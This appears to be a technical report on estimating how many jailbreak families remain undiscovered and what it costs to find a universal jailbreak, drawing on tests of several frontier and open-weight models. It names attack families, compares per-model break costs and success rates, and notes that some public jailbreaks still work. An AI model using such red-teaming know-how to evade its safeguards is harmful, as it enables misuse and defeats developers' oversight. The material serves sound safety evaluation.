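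All of these figures depend heavily on how people sort the reports into families. Suppose a second analyst decides that two of the families seen twice are each really two different families. The collection now has 42 families, with 16 seen once and 4 seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate rises only from 6% to 8%, but Chao1's minimum number of unseen families rises from 12 to 32. Disagreements of this size are likely, given how often the two experts who tested the taxonomy in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* chose different entries.

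### What happened when software testers used these estimators

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Each input is treated as a caught animal, and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. In one run on an image-reading library, the tool had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had been taken by exactly one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and by the Chao1 estimate the tool had found 78% of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours, the estimated chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million and the estimated share of paths found had risen to 98%.

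The tool never made the library crash, but the estimate still limits how likely the next input is to cause a crash. Any crash still to be found must lie on an undiscovered path, so the chance of a crash is at most the chance of finding a new path. By the same reasoning, the 6% in the jailbreak example is an upper limit on the chance that the next report contains a universal jailbreak from a new family, but not on the chance that it contains one from a known family.

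Böhme then tested the estimators on six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. For four of them, the estimated total number of paths came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours. The exceptions are more instructive for jailbreaks. For the library libxml2, the estimates after 48 hours implied a total of roughly 9,900 paths, but the tool had found more than 10,800 on average by hour 800 and was still finding more. In the run on the image library, discoveries seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths just before six hours, but then they surged, and the tool eventually found nearly 5,400.

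Such surges can happen when one lucky input, such as a file with the right identifying number, lets the tool reach a part of the program it had never reached before. A pause in the discovery of attack families could end the same way if someone found a new way to attack models or developers gave models a new ability.

### Why jailbreak reports are not random samples

The estimators assume that each catch is a random draw and that the chance of catching each species stays roughly constant. Böhme's tool did not fully meet these assumptions, because it built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new paths. The resulting errors were large at first and shrank as discoveries slowed. Böhme excludes tools that analyse the program so that every input takes a new path. Such a tool never catches the same species twice, so f₁ always equals n, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new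 discovery would stay at 100% right up to the last one.

People who look for jailbreaks fall somewhere between these tools. Researchers who want to publish something new avoid known families and seldom report rediscovering one, which removes repeats from the record and makes the estimate of unseen families too high. Imitation makes the estimate too low. Once an attack is famous, other researchers publish variants of it, as they did with GCG, and these count as repeats even though they aren't independent discoveries.

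The models under attack change as well. If a developer patches a family after the first report, it may never be reported again, and the formulas will count it as rare even if it was easy to find. A new model may also be vulnerable to families that could not have worked on any earlier model, and past reports can't show how many.

A tester can come closer to random sampling by running an automated attack generator with fixed settings against a frozen copy of a system and recording every success, including repeats. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined version of Good–Turing to estimate unexpressed knowledge in language models. A similar estimate for jailbreaks would cover only the attacks that this generator can produce against that copy, but it would still help testers compare two versions of the safeguards or decide when to stop a test.

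### Does the stock of attacks run out?

Software engineers often plot the total number of faults found in a program over time and fit a curve to it. The curves are called reliability-growth models, because a program should become more reliable as programmers fix each fault. There are more than a hundred of them, and for a forecaster the main difference is whether the stock of faults is finite. The best-known finite model, Goel–Okumoto, predicts that the number found by time t will be

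N(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

where a is the total stock and b is the rate at which testing finds each remaining fault. The main alternative is a power law,

N(t) = c·t^k

With k below 1, discoveries slow but never stop. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) explains that models without a finite total assume programmers can introduce new faults while fixing old ones.

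The two curves can be almost identical for years. In the table, the finite model has a stock of 20 families and b = 0.2, and the power law has c = 4 and k = 0.75.

| Year | Families found so far (invented data) | Finite stock | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 11 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| 10 | unknown | 17.3 | 22.5 |
| 20 | unknown | 19.6 | 37.8 |

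Both models match the first four years to the nearest whole family. Between years 10 and 20, the finite model predicts two more families and the power law predicts 15. One more year of data would hardly help tell them apart, since the models predict 1.6 and 2.1 new families in year 5 and chance alone could easily produce none or four. Böhme warns against trusting curve fitting in general because several curves can fit equally well and imply very different totals. The public record of jailbreak families covers about four years, so an estimate from a single curve fitted to it depends mostly on the choice of curve.

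According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the Goel–Okumoto model assumes, among other things, that every fault is equally easy to find and that programmers remove each one instantly and perfectly. Patches that block only one version of an attack violate the second assumption. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that even several rounds of attack testing and retraining can't give dependable guarantees, because later attacks may exploit failures the testing missed.

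It also makes little sense to assume a finite stock of attacks on a product that keeps changing. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a study of how to forecast outages in machine-learning services, discusses this difficulty for software that developers update daily or weekly. AI developers add new abilities as well as fixes, and three of the nine main jailbreak families since 2022 depend on very long prompts, tool use, or reasoning before the answer, all of which ChatGPT lacked at launch.

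Suppose the finite model still starts with 20 families and b = 0.2, but new AI models and features add three families a year. Discoveries start at four a year and settle at three, matching the additions and leaving about 15 families undiscovered. Even if developers completely closed every family on the day someone found it, people would still find three new ones each year. A steady discovery rate may therefore reflect how fast developers add features more than how well they fix faults, so forecasters should specify whether they mean one fixed system or whatever is on the market at the time.

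These models also need a sensible measure of time, t. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) plots how often human drivers had to take over from self-driving cars in California, first as raw counts and then per 1,000 miles driven. Dividing by miles changed both the level and the trend. For jailbreaks, t should be search effort, as with any count of discoveries.

The same work describes how Faddi and colleagues applied growth models to adversarial attacks in 2025. They trained an image classifier, attacked it with two known methods at set strengths, and fitted growth models to its mistakes as they retrained it. The models tracked the mistakes better when they included details such as the mix of attacks. However, the study counted only failures within stated attack families, so it supports using growth models to follow progress against known attacks but doesn't show that they can predict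 new ones.

### When a search finds nothing

Failed searches carry information too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 independent failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.1%. An attacker who succeeded at that rate would still have a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries (1 − 0.999^1000).

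The 63% is a worst case that the test can't exclude, and the most likely figure is lower. Under the assumptions of the rule of succession, 3,000 failed tries leave a 25% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000. Both figures are too high for a developer who wants to rule out a serious failure. Testers would need about 300,000 independent failed tries to bring the worst case for the next 1,000 below 1%.

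Independence is hard to achieve. If the testers produced their 3,000 prompts from 30 templates, and all the prompts from one template succeed or fail together, they have run only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. The test did not measure the success rate of an attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt.

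The same rule works with hours instead of attempts. If experts searched for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the upper bound would be one discovery per 1,000 hours. This assumes that every hour is equally productive. Testers who run out of ideas after the first few hundred hours learn less from the remaining hours, and testers who are still learning how the safeguards work may stop just before their most productive period.

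A count of zero can also miss failures that would have appeared if the same request had been tried again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without using any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

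Angell and colleagues also had another model paraphrase the requests without trying to make them more effective. For some requests, the chance of a harmful answer changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case from less than one in a million to 19%. Testers who record one answer to one wording of each request can therefore report zero failures for a system that would fail regularly in public use.

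### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Since many requests have a small but measurable chance of producing a harmful answer, a tester can look at how those chances vary and extrapolate to requests outside the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this, which produces a forecast even when the model gave no harmful answers during the test.

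For each query in the test, the method measures p, the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. It converts p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare extremes, suggests that these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is

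ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

and the score that one query in n should exceed is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the worst query by the same factor, which is 2 in the invented example below.

| How rare the query is (invented example) | Chance that it produces the harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
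| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

In this case, a test that asked each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found nothing. But the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 queries should include one that works about a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the base versions from which Anthropic had trained them. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

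The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But some misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average.

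In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the team sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when some query would succeed more than half the time.

The method can also help testers decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for generating attacks. It picked the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the model that was better more often was right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the method was right 79% of the time.

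All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues made the same assumption when they used 30% of their paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed attack generator or for ordinary users whose habits change slowly. A new attack family violates it because its queries come from a source the test did not include.

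*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when a rare kind of query is missing from the test. In the paper's game, a model must keep a password secret. Most attempts to extract the password came from four families of templates, but 0.32% came from GCG. A test of 44 attempts has about an 87% chance of containing no GCG attack, while a deployment with 891 attempts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The forecast from the small test was usually too low, because the line fitted to the common attacks carried no information about the rare one.

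Schwarzer and Niekum had designed the game to cause this error, but a similar one appeared with real prompts. They took user messages that a public dataset had marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. A better curve may not solve the problem. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict how the model will behave on rare ones.

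The proposed remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 for passwords not used in training, and it also made the model much less likely to reveal them. But the attacks were of the same kinds as in training. In another version of the game, the test contained only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment contained the others. The squared error before retraining was 13.83 in that version, compared with 3.08 in the first. Retraining again reduced it by a factor of about 60, but only by using examples from the other families, and a developer has no examples from a family that nobody has found.

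## Measuring what it costs to find the next universal jailbreak

Estimates of how many attacks remain unfound rely on assumptions that seldom hold for the jailbreak record. Cost to break, meaning the expert hours, money or computation needed to find a universal jailbreak, is easier to measure. It helps distinguish systems whose safeguards almost anyone can get past from those that only a few people can break, a difference that a tally of broken systems doesn't show.

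Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 9,000 would spend up to $100 of time and money on a jailbreak, 990 would spend up to $10,000, and 10 would spend up to $1 million. If a universal jailbreak costs $50 to find, all 10,000 can get one. At $5,000 the number falls to 1,000, and at $100,000 it falls to 10. A test team with $1 million would find a universal jailbreak in all three cases and report the same result each time.

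However, copying a jailbreak costs far less than finding one. If one of the ten best-funded attackers publishes a jailbreak, the other 9,990 people can use it for almost nothing until the developer patches it. A high cost to break keeps the number of attackers small only if the attackers who find jailbreaks keep them private or if exposure time is short. Exposure time runs from when an attacker has a working jailbreak until the developer detects and patches it.

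### What testers have to decide first

A cost figure means little unless we know who searched, what access they had, which requests they used and when they stopped.

An attacker's skill can change the number of tries needed to find a universal jailbreak by more than a factor of ten. When Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI attacked Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI's main model, 63 of their 1,000 random combinations of known techniques were universal jailbreaks. One experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 combinations from the same techniques, and 385 were universal. Someone choosing at random would need about 16 tries to find one, while the red-teamer would usually need one or two.

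The time it takes to find a jailbreak also depends on the testers' access. Testers often have grey-box access, meaning inside information that an ordinary user lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that outside testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for misuse and see each classifier's decision as it happened. That speeds up a search, so grey-box times are shorter than an outsider would need. To measure the difference, a developer would have to give equally skilled teams different levels of access to the same system.

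The choice of requests matters because developers don't protect every subject equally. UK AISI often finds jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, partly because some monitors cover only one subject. A subject with few innocent uses is also easier to defend without annoying ordinary users. Even within one subject, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Finally, testers need a stopping rule. If a team stops at its first success, its hours measure how long it took to find a universal jailbreak, but if its contract ends first, they are only a lower limit. If the developer patches the system partway through, the team is attacking a new system and should start a new count.

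### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

UK AISI has published more measurements of how long experts take to find universal jailbreaks than any other tester discussed here. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its 2025 trends report, and they produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Two OpenAI system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, add results from 2026.

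| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes | The expert applied a jailbreak that was already public |
| Unnamed leading system, released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | The expert had to develop a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
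| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours | Several rounds with grey-box access, all successful |

OpenAI changed the safeguards after the GPT-5.5 test, but its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that a configuration error kept UK AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system slightly different from the one customers received.

A trend line through these figures would be misleading, because the ten minutes were spent copying an existing jailbreak and the seven hours were spent discovering a new one. If someone had published the seven-hour jailbreak and the developer had failed to patch it, the next tester could have broken that system in minutes as well.

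The subject also changed from biology to cyber. Cyber safeguards have usually been weaker, so six hours on cyber requests in 2026 could reflect better protection than seven hours on biological ones a year earlier. The testers also had more practice, since UK AISI's staff had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards for more than a year by the time they reached GPT-5.6. UK AISI warns that progress can look "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and subjects someone measures.

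Chance matters too, because the first three times each come from a single search. If success is equally likely at any moment during a search, a first success after seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to about 275 hours, at 95% confidence. The difference between six and seven hours is therefore uninformative, but the difference between ten minutes and seven hours is harder to attribute to chance. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the later search would take at least 42 times as long as the earlier one only about 2% of the time.

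The GPT-5.6 rounds are the closest thing here to a fair comparison over time, because one team, UK AISI, repeatedly attacked one product while OpenAI patched what the team reported. UK AISI still found another universal jailbreak in the next round, and it expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI doesn't give a separate time for each round, so the time needed may have risen from, say, two hours to ten. But the result is strong evidence that patching individual reports had not made finding the next jailbreak time-consuming for this team.

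### Tests that developers ran or commissioned

In the first trial of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that refused far less often. Over about a week, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

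The two trials are consistent with the same underlying rate, even though the first looks like a success and the second a failure. If participants find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour trial will find none 44% of the time. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of testing on the next generation of classifiers had found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the old rate, a search of that length would find no universal jailbreak 63% of the time. The newer classifiers may well be stronger, but showing that would take a longer search.

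Those hours also aren't equivalent to UK AISI's. Most of the public participants were not specialists, and many must have spent their time on ideas an expert would have skipped. A system that takes a crowd thousands of hours to break might take a good team a few days.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied heavily on automated search. It spent over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, looking for universal jailbreaks. One chip would need 80 years to do that much work, and at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour it would cost about $1 million. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks:

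| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Best automated jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Same jailbreak, original safeguards active | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after more mitigations | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly reduced the model's skill, so blocking accounts for almost all of the drop from 83.0% to 10.0%. The final 0% applies only to an attack the developer already knew, as does the 99% that Anthropic reported for its Fable 5 patch, so it is weak evidence of how much effort finding a replacement would take.

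GPU-hours can be a poor guide to how hard a jailbreak is to find. UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in the same product within hours, although they had inside information and attacked versions that OpenAI was still changing. If someone spends a million dollars on computing and finds one jailbreak with 10% success, an attacker might still need less, because the search method may just have been less effective than a few skilled people.

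OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms found no qualifying jailbreak, defined as one that unlocks help OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the work. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks also failed to produce a qualifying result on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws.

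OpenAI's staff did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and then patched them. They had access to the model's reasoning and to internal safeguard policies. The four firms could see blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, which is more than a customer sees but apparently less than OpenAI's staff could.

The result from the four firms that tested Astra can't be compared with the unbroken run of successes against GPT-5.6, because those successes were UK AISI's and the red-teaming section of Astra's card reports no UK AISI round. The card also omits the firms' hours, so their result can't be used to set a lower limit on the effort needed to find a jailbreak. For its automated search, OpenAI gives a partial figure of 200,000 GPU-hours, which covers the computing used by the model under attack but not by the models attacking it. This figure therefore doesn't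 show that OpenAI searched less than it did for GPT-5.6, where it used 700,000 hours, especially as its attack tools had become more efficient.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the protected versions of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on biology questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed fewer harmless ones (95.3% versus 99%). The cost of finding a jailbreak is therefore easier to judge alongside the share of harmless requests the system refuses.

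### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Comparing developers requires giving them all the same test, which FAR.AI attempted in July 2026. Timm and colleagues prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They then ran the 1,500 attacks described above, 1,000 random and 500 chosen by the red-teamer, through three stages. In each domain, an attack passed the first stage if it worked on at least half of 8 requests, and the second if it worked on at least half of 24 others. They tried the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

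| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average spending per jailbreak, random search | Estimated cost to find one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |
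| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |

The two cost columns answer different questions. The $58 is simply what FAR.AI spent on the random search against Grok 4.5 divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, though, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. For the last column, Timm and colleagues therefore estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find a first jailbreak:

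cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* raises its estimate of the cost of finding a jailbreak when the successful attacks resemble one another, because an attacker is less likely to stumble on one idea than on any of ten separate ideas. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, it reports average spending of $24 per jailbreak but an estimated cost of $206 to find one.

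The attacker in this calculation tries each attack on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise continues to 103. The 103 comes from a standard sample-size formula for testing whether an attack works more than 75% of the time. With that many requests, the attacker has an 80% chance of recognising an attack that works 85% of the time, and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting one that works exactly 75% of the time. Without the quick trial, the attacker would pay a median of $925 per domain for Grok 4.5 instead of $164. Real attackers might pay less than either figure, since they can use a jailbreak without first proving how reliable it is.

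For the two strongest models there were no successes, so the formula would give an infinite estimated cost. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three to set a floor, which gives the $14,200. The floor depends on how much FAR.AI searched. If the team had tested twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the floor would have roughly doubled, even with the same safeguards. The floor is also the same for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak either, so we can't tell from this measure whether Claude Fable 5 is any harder to break in biology than Grok 4.5.

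Grading errors may explain part of the biology result. FAR.AI used three automated graders and checked them against human judgements. Together, the graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If they missed 33% of successes for every biology attack, even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten attacks passed in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, some results of zero may reflect attacks that narrowly missed the threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted, but argue that this doesn't change how the models rank.

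The test's largest limitation is that it left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which someone interested in only one model could afford to run. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and FAR.AI lists it among the attacks it left out. The test also covered only chat, without tools or long tasks, and did not check whether the answers were accurate. Its prices include payments to the model's developer but not the attacker's labour or the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit.

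FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak with either kind of search. UK AISI's expert had found one in six hours, which comes to $1,800 at an assumed $300 an hour. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the results may not conflict. But it would be unsafe to read "above $14,200" as the minimum any attacker would have to pay.

The ranking of the models deserves more confidence than the dollar figures, because it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the main settings of the calculation. They also sent developers a full version of the report before publication so that the companies could correct errors. The gap between $58 and $14,200 is too large for grading errors to explain, so saying only that "frontier models can be jailbroken" leaves out large differences between products.

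### Models that cost minutes to break

FAR.AI has also tested open-weight models from Chinese developers, and some took even less effort to break. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request when testers asked directly. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, still worked on all of these requests without changes. Using it took about 15 minutes. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

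The finding matters for the discovery rate because nobody had to discover a new jailbreak. A count of new families would not have changed, and an estimate based on the effort needed to invent a jailbreak would have been far too high. For a model like this, the estimate should be based on the effort needed to search social media.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports the same contrast for that model, which complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly and up to 99.4% of those made with one reusable attack. A developer could truthfully advertise the 0.3%, so refusal rates measured without attacks are almost useless as evidence of robustness.

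Attackers will also weigh the cost of a jailbreak against the capability of the model it unlocks. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated an earlier version, Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A skilled attacker may find a cheap jailbreak of a weaker model less valuable than an expensive jailbreak of a stronger one. For an unskilled attacker, the weaker model may be good enough, in which case strong safeguards on other models make little difference.

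### How success grows with repeated attempts

The cost discussed so far is that of finding one reusable jailbreak, but attackers can also keep trying on a single request. If the attempts are independent, each with chance p, at least one of k will succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula works for one request, but applying it to a whole set using the average chance can give badly wrong results, because some requests are much harder than others. In the invented set below, half of the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, 30% have a 0.1% chance, and the remaining 20% never succeed. The last column shows the forecast from giving every request the average chance, about 5%.

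| Attempts per request | Requests that succeed at least once | Prediction from the average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 53% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 100% |

A forecaster who relied on the average chance of success would expect nearly every request to succeed within 100 attempts. Someone who saw growth slow between 10 and 100 attempts might conclude that few requests were left to succeed, when another 27% had yet to do so. Real models behave similarly. If every request that Angell and colleagues put to Llama-3.1-8B had carried the average chance, almost none would have remained unsuccessful after 500 attempts, yet about a quarter were still unsuccessful after 10,000.

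When a set contains many requests with tiny chances of success, the share that still holds often follows a power law. After k attempts, the requests that remain are mostly those with a chance below about 1/k. If the share of requests with a chance below p is proportional to p^b for small p, then

share still holding after k attempts ≈ C × k^(−b)

where C is a constant. With b = 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share that holds, for example from 40% at 100 attempts to 20% at 1,000 and 10% at 10,000. A tester can estimate b from a few budgets and extend the line, but only for the same attack on the same system.

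OpenAI now reports some results this way. In one test of Astra, attackers converse with the model and adjust as they go. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This reflects a persistent attacker better than an average over single attempts does.

Grading errors also accumulate in such tests. If a grader wrongly flags 2.3% of safe answers, as FAR.AI's did, and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. A model could then appear to fail at high budgets without giving any harmful help. OpenAI notes that its scores vary more at high budgets because the model must answer safely and the grader must judge correctly on every attempt.

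OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the effort required rises exponentially if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each one. This is true if one block ruins the whole attempt. An attacker with a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards at each step has only a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps in a row. But if the attacker can retry a blocked step, 100 steps take about 105 tries, and the effort grows in proportion to the length of the task. Account bans and monitoring across conversations make retrying harder, which moves the attacker closer to the exponential case, so a test that switches them off leaves out much of the protection.

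### Combining successful and failed searches

Searches by several testers raise another problem, since some succeed and others give up. Averaging only the successes makes a system look too easy to break. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends before every patient has recovered or died, and they handle it with survival analysis. The standard estimate, known as Kaplan–Meier, multiplies the chances of getting past each success:

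S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all successes up to time t

Here S(t) is the share of searches that would still have found nothing after t hours, dᵢ is the number of testers who succeed at a given moment, and nᵢ is the number still searching just before it.

Suppose six testers attack the same frozen system. Three find a universal jailbreak, after 4, 10 and 30 hours. One gives up after 8 hours and two stop after 40.

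| Hours | Testers still searching | Event | Share of searches still unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | One succeeds | 83% |
| 8 | 5 | One gives up | 83% |
| 10 | 4 | One succeeds | 63% |
| 30 | 3 | One succeeds | 42% |
| 40 | 2 | Two stop | 42% |

The median time to break is 30 hours, because that is when the share of testers still without a jailbreak drops below half. The three successful testers took 15 hours on average, so ignoring the failures would have halved the estimate. Dividing the total of 132 hours by the three successes gives a rough rate of one jailbreak per 44 hours. If that rate held for everyone, 100 people who each spent one hour would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Effort that would deter any single hobbyist may therefore not deter a large community that shares what it finds.

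The method assumes that testers who quit were as likely to find a jailbreak as those who continued. If people quit when they see no way forward, finding a jailbreak takes more effort than the method estimates. The method also assumes that testers work independently, but the work of six people who share ideas all day is closer to one large search than to six small ones.

### Reading a "no jailbreak found" result

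A failed search for a jailbreak is evidence about the attacks testers tried, at the effort they put in. The choice of attacks alone can spoil an evaluation. For example, in November 2026, UK AISI published a case study in which it undermined claims that AI monitors were reliable. The table below lists what to check, using FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 as an example.

| Question | Why it matters | FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 |
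|---|---|---|
| Which version did they test, and when? | Patches and new features change the system | The version available in the week of July 13, 2026 |
| What counted as a success? | A strict threshold turns near misses into zeros | At least 75% of 72 requests in one domain |
| Who chose the attacks? | Experts find far more than random search | Random choice for 1,000, one red-teamer for 500 |
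| Could the attacks adapt to the target? | Adaptive attacks do better against strong safeguards | No |
| What could the testers see? | Inside information speeds up a search | The same replies that a paying customer gets |
| What kind of task did they try? | Chat results may not carry over to agents | Chat only, with some scripted follow-ups |
| How much did they search, and why did they stop? | The effort sets the lower limit on cost | A fixed set of 1,500 attacks, giving a floor of $14,200 |
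| How often did the grader miss a success? | Missed successes look like robustness | 23.6% of the time, measured on weaker models |
| What did the cost leave out? | Labour can cost more than computing | Labour and the work of building the toolkit |
| How many harmless requests did the system refuse? | Blocking everything would also stop every jailbreak | The cost estimate ignores this |
| What have other testers found? | One success outweighs many failures | No universal jailbreak by June 2026, after thousands of hours of testing |

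## Testing defences against attack families they were not built for

Cost measurements show how hard a system is to break with today's attacks. To estimate how well a defence will cope with a family that appears next year, a tester can keep every example of an existing family out of the defence's training, then measure how many of those examples the defence blocks. Attacks used only for testing in this way are called held-out attacks.

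### Leaving out one family at a time

The full procedure starts with a collection of known jailbreaks, sorted by family. The tester removes one family, trains or patches the defence on the others, and measures the share of the removed jailbreaks that the defence blocks. The tester then puts that family back and repeats the process with the next one, using a fresh copy of the defence.

A regression test reruns old jailbreaks to check that they "remain covered" (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), meaning that the developer's fixes still work. A good result is only weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI found no material regressions when it reran old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, even though its staff found new ones that worked.

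The invented results below show how far apart the two tests can be.

| Family (invented example) | Blocked when the training included this family | Blocked when the training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 98% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 97% | 60% |
| Multi-turn escalation | 94% | 50% |
| Ciphers | 99% | 35% |
| Optimised suffixes | 99% | 15% |
| Average | 97% | 48% |

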